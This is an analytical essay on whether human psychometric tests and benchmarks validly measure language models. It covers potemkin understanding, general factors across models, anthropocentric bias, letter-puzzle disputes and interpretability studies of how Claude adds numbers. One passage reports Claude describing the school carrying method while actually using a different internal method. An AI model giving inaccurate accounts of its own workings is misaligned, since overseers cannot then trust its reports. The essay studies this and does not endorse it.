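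The habit of agreeing is easy to miss in average scores. If a model answers "agree a little" to both "is outgoing" and "is quiet", it gets 4 points for the first and 2 for the second, which is scored in reverse. Its average is 3, the middle of the scale. Human averages on the Big Five traits are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, so a researcher who compared only the averages might report that the model had a human-like personality.

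*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate people's answers to a four-part questionnaire. The simulated average scores did not differ significantly from real people's on any part. But a statistical model with four traits narrowly missed the usual standard of fit across the two sets of answers, and the fit got worse as the researchers required more of its terms to match.

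*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance is hard to achieve even between human populations, so a model's failure to achieve it is weak evidence of how well the model can imitate a personality. That is a fair point about imitation, but it doesn't justify comparing the model's scores with people's. Psychologists have the same reason to distrust a comparison of scores between two countries when they find that the test works differently in each.

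Most of this evidence concerns personality. Ability tests don't necessarily fail in the same way, since a habit of agreeing can't produce a correct proof. The more serious worry about ability tests is that a model might answer the exam questions correctly but fail at all the tasks the exam was supposed to represent.

### Passing the exam without the concept

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why we can learn so much about a person from a short exam. A concept such as the haiku covers an enormous number of possible poems, so in principle people could misunderstand it in an enormous number of ways, but in practice they misunderstand it in only a few. Someone who believes that the three lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku that way and make the same mistake in poem after poem. An examiner can therefore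 choose a small set of questions that nobody with a human misconception would get entirely right. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a "keystone".

The researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and only one such rule is correct. A keystone set of questions works for people because any wrong rule a person might hold gives a wrong answer to at least one question. But a language model might follow a wrong rule that no person would hold, and that rule might answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly only façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce rhyming words when asked to use it, and then correctly answered that its words did not rhyme.

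To see how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model first defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use each concept in three ways: deciding whether something was an example of it, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

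Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, but it is scaled so that 1 means guessing, so the models got about 28% of those answers wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, undoes similar scaling elsewhere in the results, which halves those rates. The lower figures are easier to understand but still high for a test-taker that has just given a correct definition.

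The main weakness is that the researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and for simple rhymes this is convincing. But many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. Another task was to identify which of 40 responses from a Reddit forum showed a given psychological bias, and sensible people might disagree about that. Ying and colleagues found widespread disagreement between ordinary people and the official answers on other benchmarks, so a human comparison would have been valuable here too.

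Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automated test. It begins with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, that a model has answered correctly. The model then writes five related questions, answers them and marks its own work, and any conflict between answer and mark counts against it. The average score was 0.62 on the scale where guessing scores 1, which is equivalent to a conflict in 31% of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound, since a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. This assumes that each conflict comes from a misunderstanding of the concept, but some could come from a slip or a badly written question.

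In a simpler check, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, said which it was. This check covered the original seven models plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least consistent of the nine, yet Claude had the lowest failure rate on the MMLU-based test and GPT-4o the third lowest. If both procedures measured a single trait of "misunderstanding", we would expect them to rank the models in a similar order.

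All of these models came out in early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer ones, so we can't infer from the failure rates how today's leading systems would do. On the broader question of whether models make human mistakes, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that were supposed to answer as particular people would, and looked for 16 effects found in a human sample, most of them well-known biases. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and the five others reproduced between 5 and 7. In one task, every model chose the option that gave the best chance of being right, while only 30% of people did. So a model can differ from people by making fewer mistakes, even when it is supposed to imitate them.

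### A valid exam is not the same as an intelligent machine

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human benchmarks are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is the most precise version of the claim that a machine has to be human-like before we can judge it fairly. But the conclusion goes slightly further than their definitions allow. Under those definitions, a benchmark is valid if any misunderstanding a model might have would make it answer at least one question wrong. Human-like misunderstandings would meet that condition, but so would strange ones that the questions happened to expose.

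An exam could still be designed around the mistakes that machines make. If models can define a haiku but miscount syllables when writing one, an examiner can ask for twenty haikus and check the syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues tried something similar. They added questions about using a concept to the original question asking for its definition, then simulated how well models that passed this longer exam would do on ten further questions. The improvement was modest. This suggests that a good exam for those models would need to be much longer or more varied than one for people, though such an exam may be possible.

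Whether a human exam is valid for a machine is also separate from whether the machine is intelligent. If a machine got everything wrong in the same way confused students do, a human exam would be valid for it and would correctly show that it understood nothing. Another machine might apply a concept perfectly by a method no person could follow. It would pass the exam, but the pass alone would be poor evidence of its ability, because we would not yet know which misunderstandings the exam could rule out in such a machine. We would need more evidence, but we would have no reason to lower its score.

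Hospital records offer a practical way to check whether medical exams made for people are also useful for judging models. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks built from medical exams. Examiners have refined those exams over decades by observing human doctors, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for a model. They propose comparing a model's score on written cases with its accuracy on similar patients in hospital records. If the score predicts that accuracy, the exam is useful for judging models, whether or not they reason as doctors do. When they tried this on real clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

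### A general factor across models

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which gives psychologists another reason to trust a few results. These correlations underlie the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Charles Spearman noticed them in 1904 and proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for g in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

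The method first puts the benchmarks on a common scale, so that each score shows how far a model is above or below that benchmark's average. It then calculates the correlation between each pair of benchmarks and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Krakauer calls this sum the G-factor. If every pair among five benchmarks had the same correlation, r, the factor would capture (1 + 4r) ÷ 5 of the variation. That is 20% when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 60% when r is 0.5, and 100% when they all rank and space the models identically.

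In people, the first factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare, and all 28 pairs of them were positively correlated. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

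| Models included | Number of models | Share captured by the G-factor |
|---|---|---|
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| All 19 | 19 | 90% |
| All 19, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |

The 90% figure is inflated because later models are better at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related. Removing this trend lowers it to 77%, still well above the human range. Ilić and Gignac found 66% in a study of 591 models. A strong common factor is therefore fairly well established, at least for the models and benchmarks of that period.

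Krakauer's "rise and fall" is less secure. He attributes the drop from 92% to 77% to companies moving from a shared recipe of ever larger models towards different specialisms. But each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual releases could account for much of the change. His figure of 64% on four benchmarks, for models released after September 2024, comes from only four models, which he says are too few for a statistical test. No second factor passed a test in any group large enough to check.

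He also reports that, once the G-factor is removed, models that are relatively strong on one benchmark tend to be relatively weak on others, which he reads as evidence of trade-offs between skills. Much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on at least one other. With five benchmarks, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

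### What the factor can mean

A general factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure how good any of them is. Between the two periods in the table, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80% while the factor's share fell. If every model scored 99% on every benchmark, there would be no differences between them and so no factor. We therefore can't conclude from a strong G-factor that a particular model is generally intelligent, or from a weaker one that AI is moving away from AGI.

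It's also unclear what produces the factor. Spearman thought that a single mental capacity lay behind g, but Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can be correlated because the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. Language models can also do well or badly across the board because companies train them on much of the same internet text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues add that the common factor may largely reflect how much computing power and data went into training. Removing the trend over time doesn't rule this out, since two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

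Sühr and colleagues object when developers cite a new benchmark's agreement with older ones as evidence that it tests general intelligence. The scores would agree just as strongly if all the benchmarks measured the scale of training. But a model may acquire a general ability through a large training run, as a child may through years of schooling, so finding that computing power drives the scores would not prove that the ability is an illusion. Ilić and Gignac more modestly call the factor general "achievement".

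Psychologists can't control everything a child learns from. Machine learning researchers can investigate this question more directly, by training models that differ only in data or computing power and seeing which scores change.

### Rankings that measure no trait

A benchmark may be useful even if nobody knows what trait it measures. Moritz Hardt makes this case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the usual complaints, including that developers tailor their systems to the test, but points out that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks. He thinks this worked because model rankings are much more reliable than the scores.

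His best evidence comes from programs that classify images. Researchers found that popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, as on the much bigger ImageNet. They then built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was as different as possible in content. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy, unlike ranking, did not carry over even between similar datasets. An engineer choosing between two designs could therefore rely on the ranking without any theory of what "seeing" is.

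Sühr and colleagues agree that rankings are valuable for this purpose, within limits. Some researchers have found that results on an original test and a recreated one can be unrelated or go in opposite directions. They also argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on another that looks much the same. Hardt shares part of this concern in a 2025 book of the same title, and warns that test results can be especially deceptive when comparing humans with machines.

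Even among language models, Hardt doesn't expect the old stability to hold. Developers now train on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material that resembles the test. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so someone has to decide how much each task counts. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours a model that is good at law. With some ways of combining results, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders, much as a spoiler candidate can change who wins an election.

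Hardt corrects for unequal preparation by giving every model the same extra training on material for the task before the test. This makes comparisons between language models fairer, but it would be much harder to do for a model and a person. The person might need a few worked examples where the model needs thousands, and can't read all the web text the model has already seen.

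## Is a non-human way of solving a problem real competence?

A model can pass an exam without the ability the exam is meant to test, as Mancoridis and colleagues warned, or fail despite having it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that AI researchers guard against undeserved passes but neglect undeserved failures, and that they are too quick to dismiss a success when the model reached it by a method people don't use. A later version, Rathkopf and Millière (2026), appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026.

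### Failing for the wrong reason

Test scores don't always reflect what students know, because students can cheat or panic. Psychologists therefore separate performance from competence, meaning what the test-taker can do under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use the distinction almost entirely to explain away good results. They suspect the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphic bias (crediting a non-human system with human qualities without sufficient evidence). But they don't think researchers become impartial by adopting the opposite bias.

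The term "auxiliary oversight" refers to the habit of treating every failure as incompetence. Auxiliary factors are conditions that lower a score without being part of the ability under test.

Some tests require a skill besides the one they are meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. But judging sentences on request is a separate skill from following grammar. She could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods, and comparing probabilities often gave better results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the parallel example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

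A model may also fail a test because it is allowed too little computation. Huginn-0125 is an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it produces a word. In one test it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions the model wrongly favoured "jars". With nothing else changed, more repetitions led it to favour "glow sticks". Ordinary language models get a similar benefit from writing out intermediate steps, so a test that requires an immediate answer can understate their ability.

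One process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. The models first memorised many answers and later formed a general method. For a while after that, the memorised answers still lowered their scores on new sums.

A sceptic could fairly worry that, with enough such excuses, no failure would count against a model. The grammar example suggests a limit. Millière and Rathkopf accept the extra demand as an excuse because it lowers performance and because judging sentences on request is conceptually separate from tracking grammar. Anyone who blames an auxiliary factor should therefore remove it and show that the score recovers. The "ideal conditions" need a limit too, since unlimited time and memory would make almost any system look competent. An ability that appears only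 under ideal conditions is also of little use to a hospital that can't provide them.

### Two disputed comparisons

Comparisons between people and machines are especially easy to get wrong because the two often take the test under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over sentences nested inside other sentences, such as "The keys that the man whom the dogs chase holds are old." Each verb has to agree with its own noun, which may be several words away. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled such sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he reran the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

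It is hard to say exactly how many examples in a prompt equal a training session for a person, so "matched" conditions are only roughly equivalent. But Lampinen's result still undermines the original conclusion, which depended on a plainly unequal comparison.

A longer dispute concerns letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", for example, most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat 57 students on most such puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the model relied on familiar material, so they invented alphabets by shuffling letters or replacing them with symbols. In an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j", for example, "x y l k" becomes "x y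 l w", so "f z t n" becomes "f z t j". Someone who understands "next letter" should solve these puzzles almost as easily as the originals.

People solved 75% of the simplest puzzles across all the alphabets, and their accuracy stayed roughly steady as the alphabets became stranger. GPT-3 solved 49% and GPT-4 solved 45%, and their accuracy fell sharply on the unfamiliar alphabets. The comparison was less clear on harder puzzles, because people did badly too. On the most complex ones, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%.

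Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count to find each letter's position, which language models are known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and solved the puzzles about as well as people. They hadn't told it to use code or explained why position mattered.

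This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles under some conditions, but weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code could also reason at length before answering. The improvement might have come from the code, the extra reasoning or both. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in an invented alphabet. So the models had at least part of the skill they supposedly lacked.

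Counting doesn't obviously explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one entry missing, such as a grid with the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a gap. When they moved the gap away from the bottom-right corner, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had not simply misread the layout. It may have relied on continuing a sequence, which works only when the gap comes last. But GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, and nobody in this exchange tested whether giving it more room to reason would have restored its score.

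Later studies have had mixed results. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B also fell as the alphabet moved further from the usual one. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched people on one set of analogies, while GPT-4 and a larger Llama model did not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined the internal workings of two models as they solved letter puzzles. With two examples in the prompt, both largely solved puzzles that required the next letter. Puzzles that required the previous letter were harder. On these, one of the models, Gemma, got the letter that had to change right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. A person who understood "next" would probably not have so much trouble with "previous".

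The models in the original dispute are now old. Given GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-2, the best current systems could probably solve problems with shuffled alphabets. That doesn't show that GPT-3 could, because developers may have added the ability since.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

It is easier to judge whether a non-human method shows real competence if we know what the method is. Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, have examined how Claude adds two-digit numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. According to the paper, Claude neither looks up sums in a huge memorised table nor uses the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

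For 36 + 59, the rough path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets about 92. The precise path uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a one. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so a procedure like this gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five.

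Claude uses some of the same machinery outside explicit arithmetic problems. The component that handles "6 plus 9" was also active when Claude read a table of astronomical measurements and had to predict when an observation would end, given that it had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. In another text, Claude had to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" component with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude was using the component for the addition.

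Claude described the method taught in school, including carrying the one, when asked how it had reached 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to do the sums.

The model does more than look up memorised sums, at least for sums like this one, because a table of whole answers would not need one path to estimate the rough answer and another to find the last digit. The model does use stored facts about single digits, as most people do.

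Anyone who counts only the school method as real addition needs a reason other than that humans use it. One good reason is that it works for numbers of any length. Claude's method relies on an estimate accurate to within five, which gets harder to produce as the numbers grow, and a two-digit example doesn't show that the method works for longer numbers. Defenders of the model therefore shouldn't conclude from 36 + 59 that it can add in general, but they can conclude that its method covers many cases it need not have memorised, which is a large part of what we mean by competence.

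Claude's false account of its method is a reason to distrust what it says about how it works, but it doesn't make the sum less correct or the method less general. People also give false accounts of what they do. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, one patient stood up and walked. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the word, yet he explained the walk by saying he wanted a drink.

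Anthropic says that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be a product of the tools. But other researchers have also found unfamiliar methods of addition. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Roughly, distance along the spring tracks a number's size, and position around the coil tracks remainders such as its last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, and the helix also plays a part in subtraction and multiplication.

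Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, found a similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. Few people would do it that way, but the procedure is sensible, and it applies the model's skill at addition to a different kind of problem.

The 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is less flattering, describing language models in its subtitle as solving maths with a "bag of heuristics". The disagreement is partly about words, because calling a method a heuristic doesn't tell us how often it fails. Claude's rough estimate and its last-digit rule are each heuristics, and together they give an exact answer.

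### Where shortcuts break

Chollet's example of Deep Blue shows why people care about how a system solves a problem. Deep Blue's way of playing chess was flawed because it carried over to so little else. Its difference from human thought was at most a hint of that limitation.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) identified a shortcut that language models use in addition and that fails predictably. A model writes the sum from left to right, so it must choose the first digit before writing the later ones, even though a carry from the right could change that first digit. The paper found that the models looked ahead just one digit to anticipate the carry.

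We can often find the first digit of a sum by looking one column ahead. In 47 + 38, the tens digits add up to 7 and the units add up to 15, so the first digit must be 8. In 4,736 + 5,268, the thousands digits and the hundreds digits each add up to 9, so looking one column ahead doesn't tell us whether the answer starts with 9 or with 10. We have to go all the way to the units, where 6 + 8 produces a carry that runs through every column and makes the answer 10,004.

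When adding two numbers with random digits, looking one column ahead leaves the carry uncertain only if that column's digits add up to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. With four numbers, that column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the outcome is uncertain whenever its digits add up to a total ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens in 30% of cases. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers and fails for several.

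A tester who saw only two-number sums might credit these models with a general ability to add. Knowing the models' method would correct that mistake and show the tester which sums to try next, so critics of machine competence are right in this case to look past the score. But the method is poor because it ignores information that the answer depends on, and a person who looked only one column ahead would make the same errors.

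The same finding could also support Millière and Rathkopf. A model that can write out its working can add the columns from the right instead of guessing at a carry. If its score then recovered, the shortcut would reflect a limit on its immediate answers, not on what it can do when it writes out the steps. Finding that a model uses a shortcut therefore doesn't settle whether it is competent until someone has tested whether it can use another method.

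### Does thinking need a body or a brain?

Some objections to machine intelligence don't depend on how well a machine performs. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass Turing's test by manipulating symbols without understanding anything. In his Chinese Room example, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for arranging symbols, and his written replies pass for those of a Chinese speaker even though he still doesn't understand the language.

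Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, replies that no single part of the brain understands language either. Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, processes the structure of sentences without access to their meaning, yet the person understands. Searle's man may be like Broca's area, one part of a system that understands as a whole. So we can't infer from one part's lack of understanding that the whole lacks it too, though this doesn't show that the room understands Chinese.

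Searle's example is also no evidence that a machine will fail at anything, because he assumes the room gives good answers. Someone could accept his whole argument and still agree that the room can answer questions in Chinese. The remaining dispute is about the word "understanding", or about conscious experience, which Gilestro deliberately leaves out of his account of intelligence.

Millière and Rathkopf object to any definition of a mental ability that includes what the thinker is made of. If doing arithmetic means doing it with neurons, then no silicon machine can do arithmetic, and no experiment could show otherwise. They want researchers to compare the procedures that systems follow, regardless of material. This is a good reply to a definition, but someone could instead propose, as an empirical hypothesis, that certain abilities need a living body. That hypothesis should predict which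 tasks a machine without a body will fail.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) takes a moderate view of this kind. It argues that chatbots seem to meet traditional ideas of intelligence, but that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, require language combined with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. Chatbots lack a body and apparently lack awareness. This view has since become harder to defend for mathematics. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, software without a body has solved a famous open problem. A body might still matter for symphonies and theories of physics, which are different kinds of achievement from a proof.

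Requiring an intelligent system to be biological or have a body is also different from requiring it to be human-like. An octopus is alive and has a body, but its nervous system is very unlike ours. Pothos and Widdows themselves deny that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals.

It is hard to find anyone who holds that only human-like processes count as real competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this position "mechanistic chauvinism" and sum it up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds", but they name no one who defends it. Maudlin comes close by requiring a process appropriately similar to ours. Depending on what "appropriately" means, though, a machine with a general method of its own might qualify.

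Some linguists sound stricter. *Language Models Model Language* (2025), which disagrees with them, reports that prominent critics want language models to show knowledge of "deep structure" or a grounded grasp of meaning. But much of the argument in linguistics is about whether language models can help explain how people learn and use language. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reviews the objections to using them for this. A machine that produced perfect English by a non-human method would explain little about English speakers, but it would still be competent at English. Millière (2024) suggests in *Language Models as Models of Language* that it may be too early to dismiss the models even for linguistics.

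Mechanistic chauvinism is better understood as a habit than as a school of thought. People fall into the habit when they learn that a model does a task in a strange way and conclude, without testing, that it can't do the task well.

### People as a place to start looking

Millière and Rathkopf consider an objection to their own view, that human thought is the only proper standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinkers who use language, and language models learn from what people write. They reply that researchers should begin with human abilities, and probably have to, but should use them only as a "search template", an idea from the philosopher Ali Boyle. A researcher looks for something like a human ability, studies what she finds, and revises her description of the ability if the machine works differently.

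When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds numbers, they considered the school method as one possibility and found something that didn't match it. If they had treated the school method as necessary for addition, they would have reported only that Claude does not add.

A human template finds abilities that resemble our own and can miss others. Gilestro illustrates this with animals. We call octopuses intelligent partly because they open jars and find their way through mazes, which we can do ourselves and easily recognise. Fish can't open jars, but they may have sophisticated abilities that we rarely test, such as memory for large three-dimensional territories. Millière and Rathkopf expect repeated revision to move researchers away from their human starting point, but this isn't guaranteed, because a researcher who never thinks of testing a fish's spatial memory will have no results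 to prompt a revision.

The octopus comparison is also limited for language models, because a model has often seen a lot of material similar to its test, whereas an octopus that opens a jar has not read thousands of descriptions of how to do it. Gilestro answers that nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. That is true of learning in general, but we do discount an exam result if the student saw the questions beforehand, and a tester needs to know which case a model resembles. He also points out that language models are far smaller than their training data, so they can't be tables of everything they have read. They could still have memorised parts of it, or learned shortcuts like those Baeumel and colleagues found.

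The comparison with animals reveals another error, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation" in 2013. It combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people exercise it, so the tester compares an animal or a machine with an idealised person. Lewis and Mitchell avoided this by testing real people. GPT-4 scored 20% on the hardest letter puzzles, which might have looked like proof that it couldn't reason at all if they hadn't found that people scored only 26%.

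Gilestro thinks that some critics of AI would accept no performance as evidence. He compares them with the readers who dismissed Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent Bostonians had questioned her and confirmed that she wrote the poems, yet Thomas Jefferson still called the work "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, but he argues that a standard no performance could meet is not a test. His criticism is fair to anyone who says "mere imitation" whatever a model does. It doesn't apply to Lewis and Mitchell, who specified which changes a competent reasoner should handle and then tested models on them.

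### A test that both sides could accept

The two sides agree more than their arguments suggest. Lewis and Mitchell want a system to keep succeeding when a problem is changed. Millière and Rathkopf say that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's computations are, and they would not say that a giant table of memorised sums can add. Both could accept robust success on changed and unfamiliar problems as the main evidence of competence, and also examine the mechanism where possible.

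For the letter puzzles, this would mean deciding in advance which changes, such as a new alphabet, leave the underlying problem the same. People and models would get the same instructions and practice examples. If a model failed, the testers would remove one suspected obstacle at a time. For instance, they could allow step-by-step reasoning without code, and then code without lengthy reasoning, to separate the two explanations that Webb and colleagues did not distinguish. A failure that persisted after every reasonable change would be strong evidence that the model lacked the ability.

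Knowing the mechanism helps testers choose hard cases. Someone who knew that a model looked only one digit ahead would try 4,736 + 5,268 rather than many easier sums. Correct answers to such cases would be better evidence of competence than a high average on random sums. But the model has to actually use that mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern inside a network that looks meaningful but has little effect on what the network does.

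An easier approach is to ask for the rule as well as the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did this with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using puzzles from ConceptARC, a relative of the ARC tests. For both the models and people, the researchers marked the finished grids, then judged by hand whether each stated rule captured the idea behind the puzzle. This can reveal right answers that came with wrong rules. But Claude's account of carrying the one shows that a correct rule may not be the one the model followed. A tester can treat the stated rule as a guess about the method and check it with a new puzzle on which that rule and a likely shortcut give different answers.

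For now, testers will have to rely mostly on giving systems altered versions of problems. In 2025 Anthropic said it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. At that rate, nobody could trace how OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

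## Can intelligence be measured without reference to people?

Millière and Rathkopf start from human abilities, but other researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a formula that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and described it as "in no way anthropocentric". They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

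### Legg and Hutter's formula

In this theory, an agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and each reward is a number from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads before the coins settle. A player who guesses correctly keeps the coins. The player is the agent, the winnings are the reward, and the environment is everything else in the game. With fair coins, the agent's best strategy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

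The formula uses the total reward an agent can expect in each environment. It covers only environments in which this total can't exceed 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't take an ordinary average. They give simple environments more weight. The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, for example, because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no short description. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of this quantity over every environment that a computer could simulate:

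2^(−complexity) × expected reward

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The weights also avoid the No Free Lunch problem, which arises only when every problem counts equally.

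Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one.

### How the description language can reverse a ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, and two agents earned these rewards in them:

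| Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 8 + 0.1 ÷ 32, or 0.253. B's is 0.241. A scores higher because it does better in the simplest environment, which carries the most weight, even though B does much better in the other two.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In another language, the description of the first environment might take 3 bits, the second 2, and the third still 5. The first two weights would then swap, lowering A's score to 0.166 and raising B's to 0.303. B would lead, although neither agent had changed.

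Computer scientists can often ignore the choice of programming language when they study complexity. With a translator of fixed length, a program written in one language can run in another, so the choice changes any complexity by at most the translator's length. But Legg and Hutter use complexity as an exponent, so a difference of one bit doubles or halves a weight, as in the example. A 100-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about a million trillion trillion.

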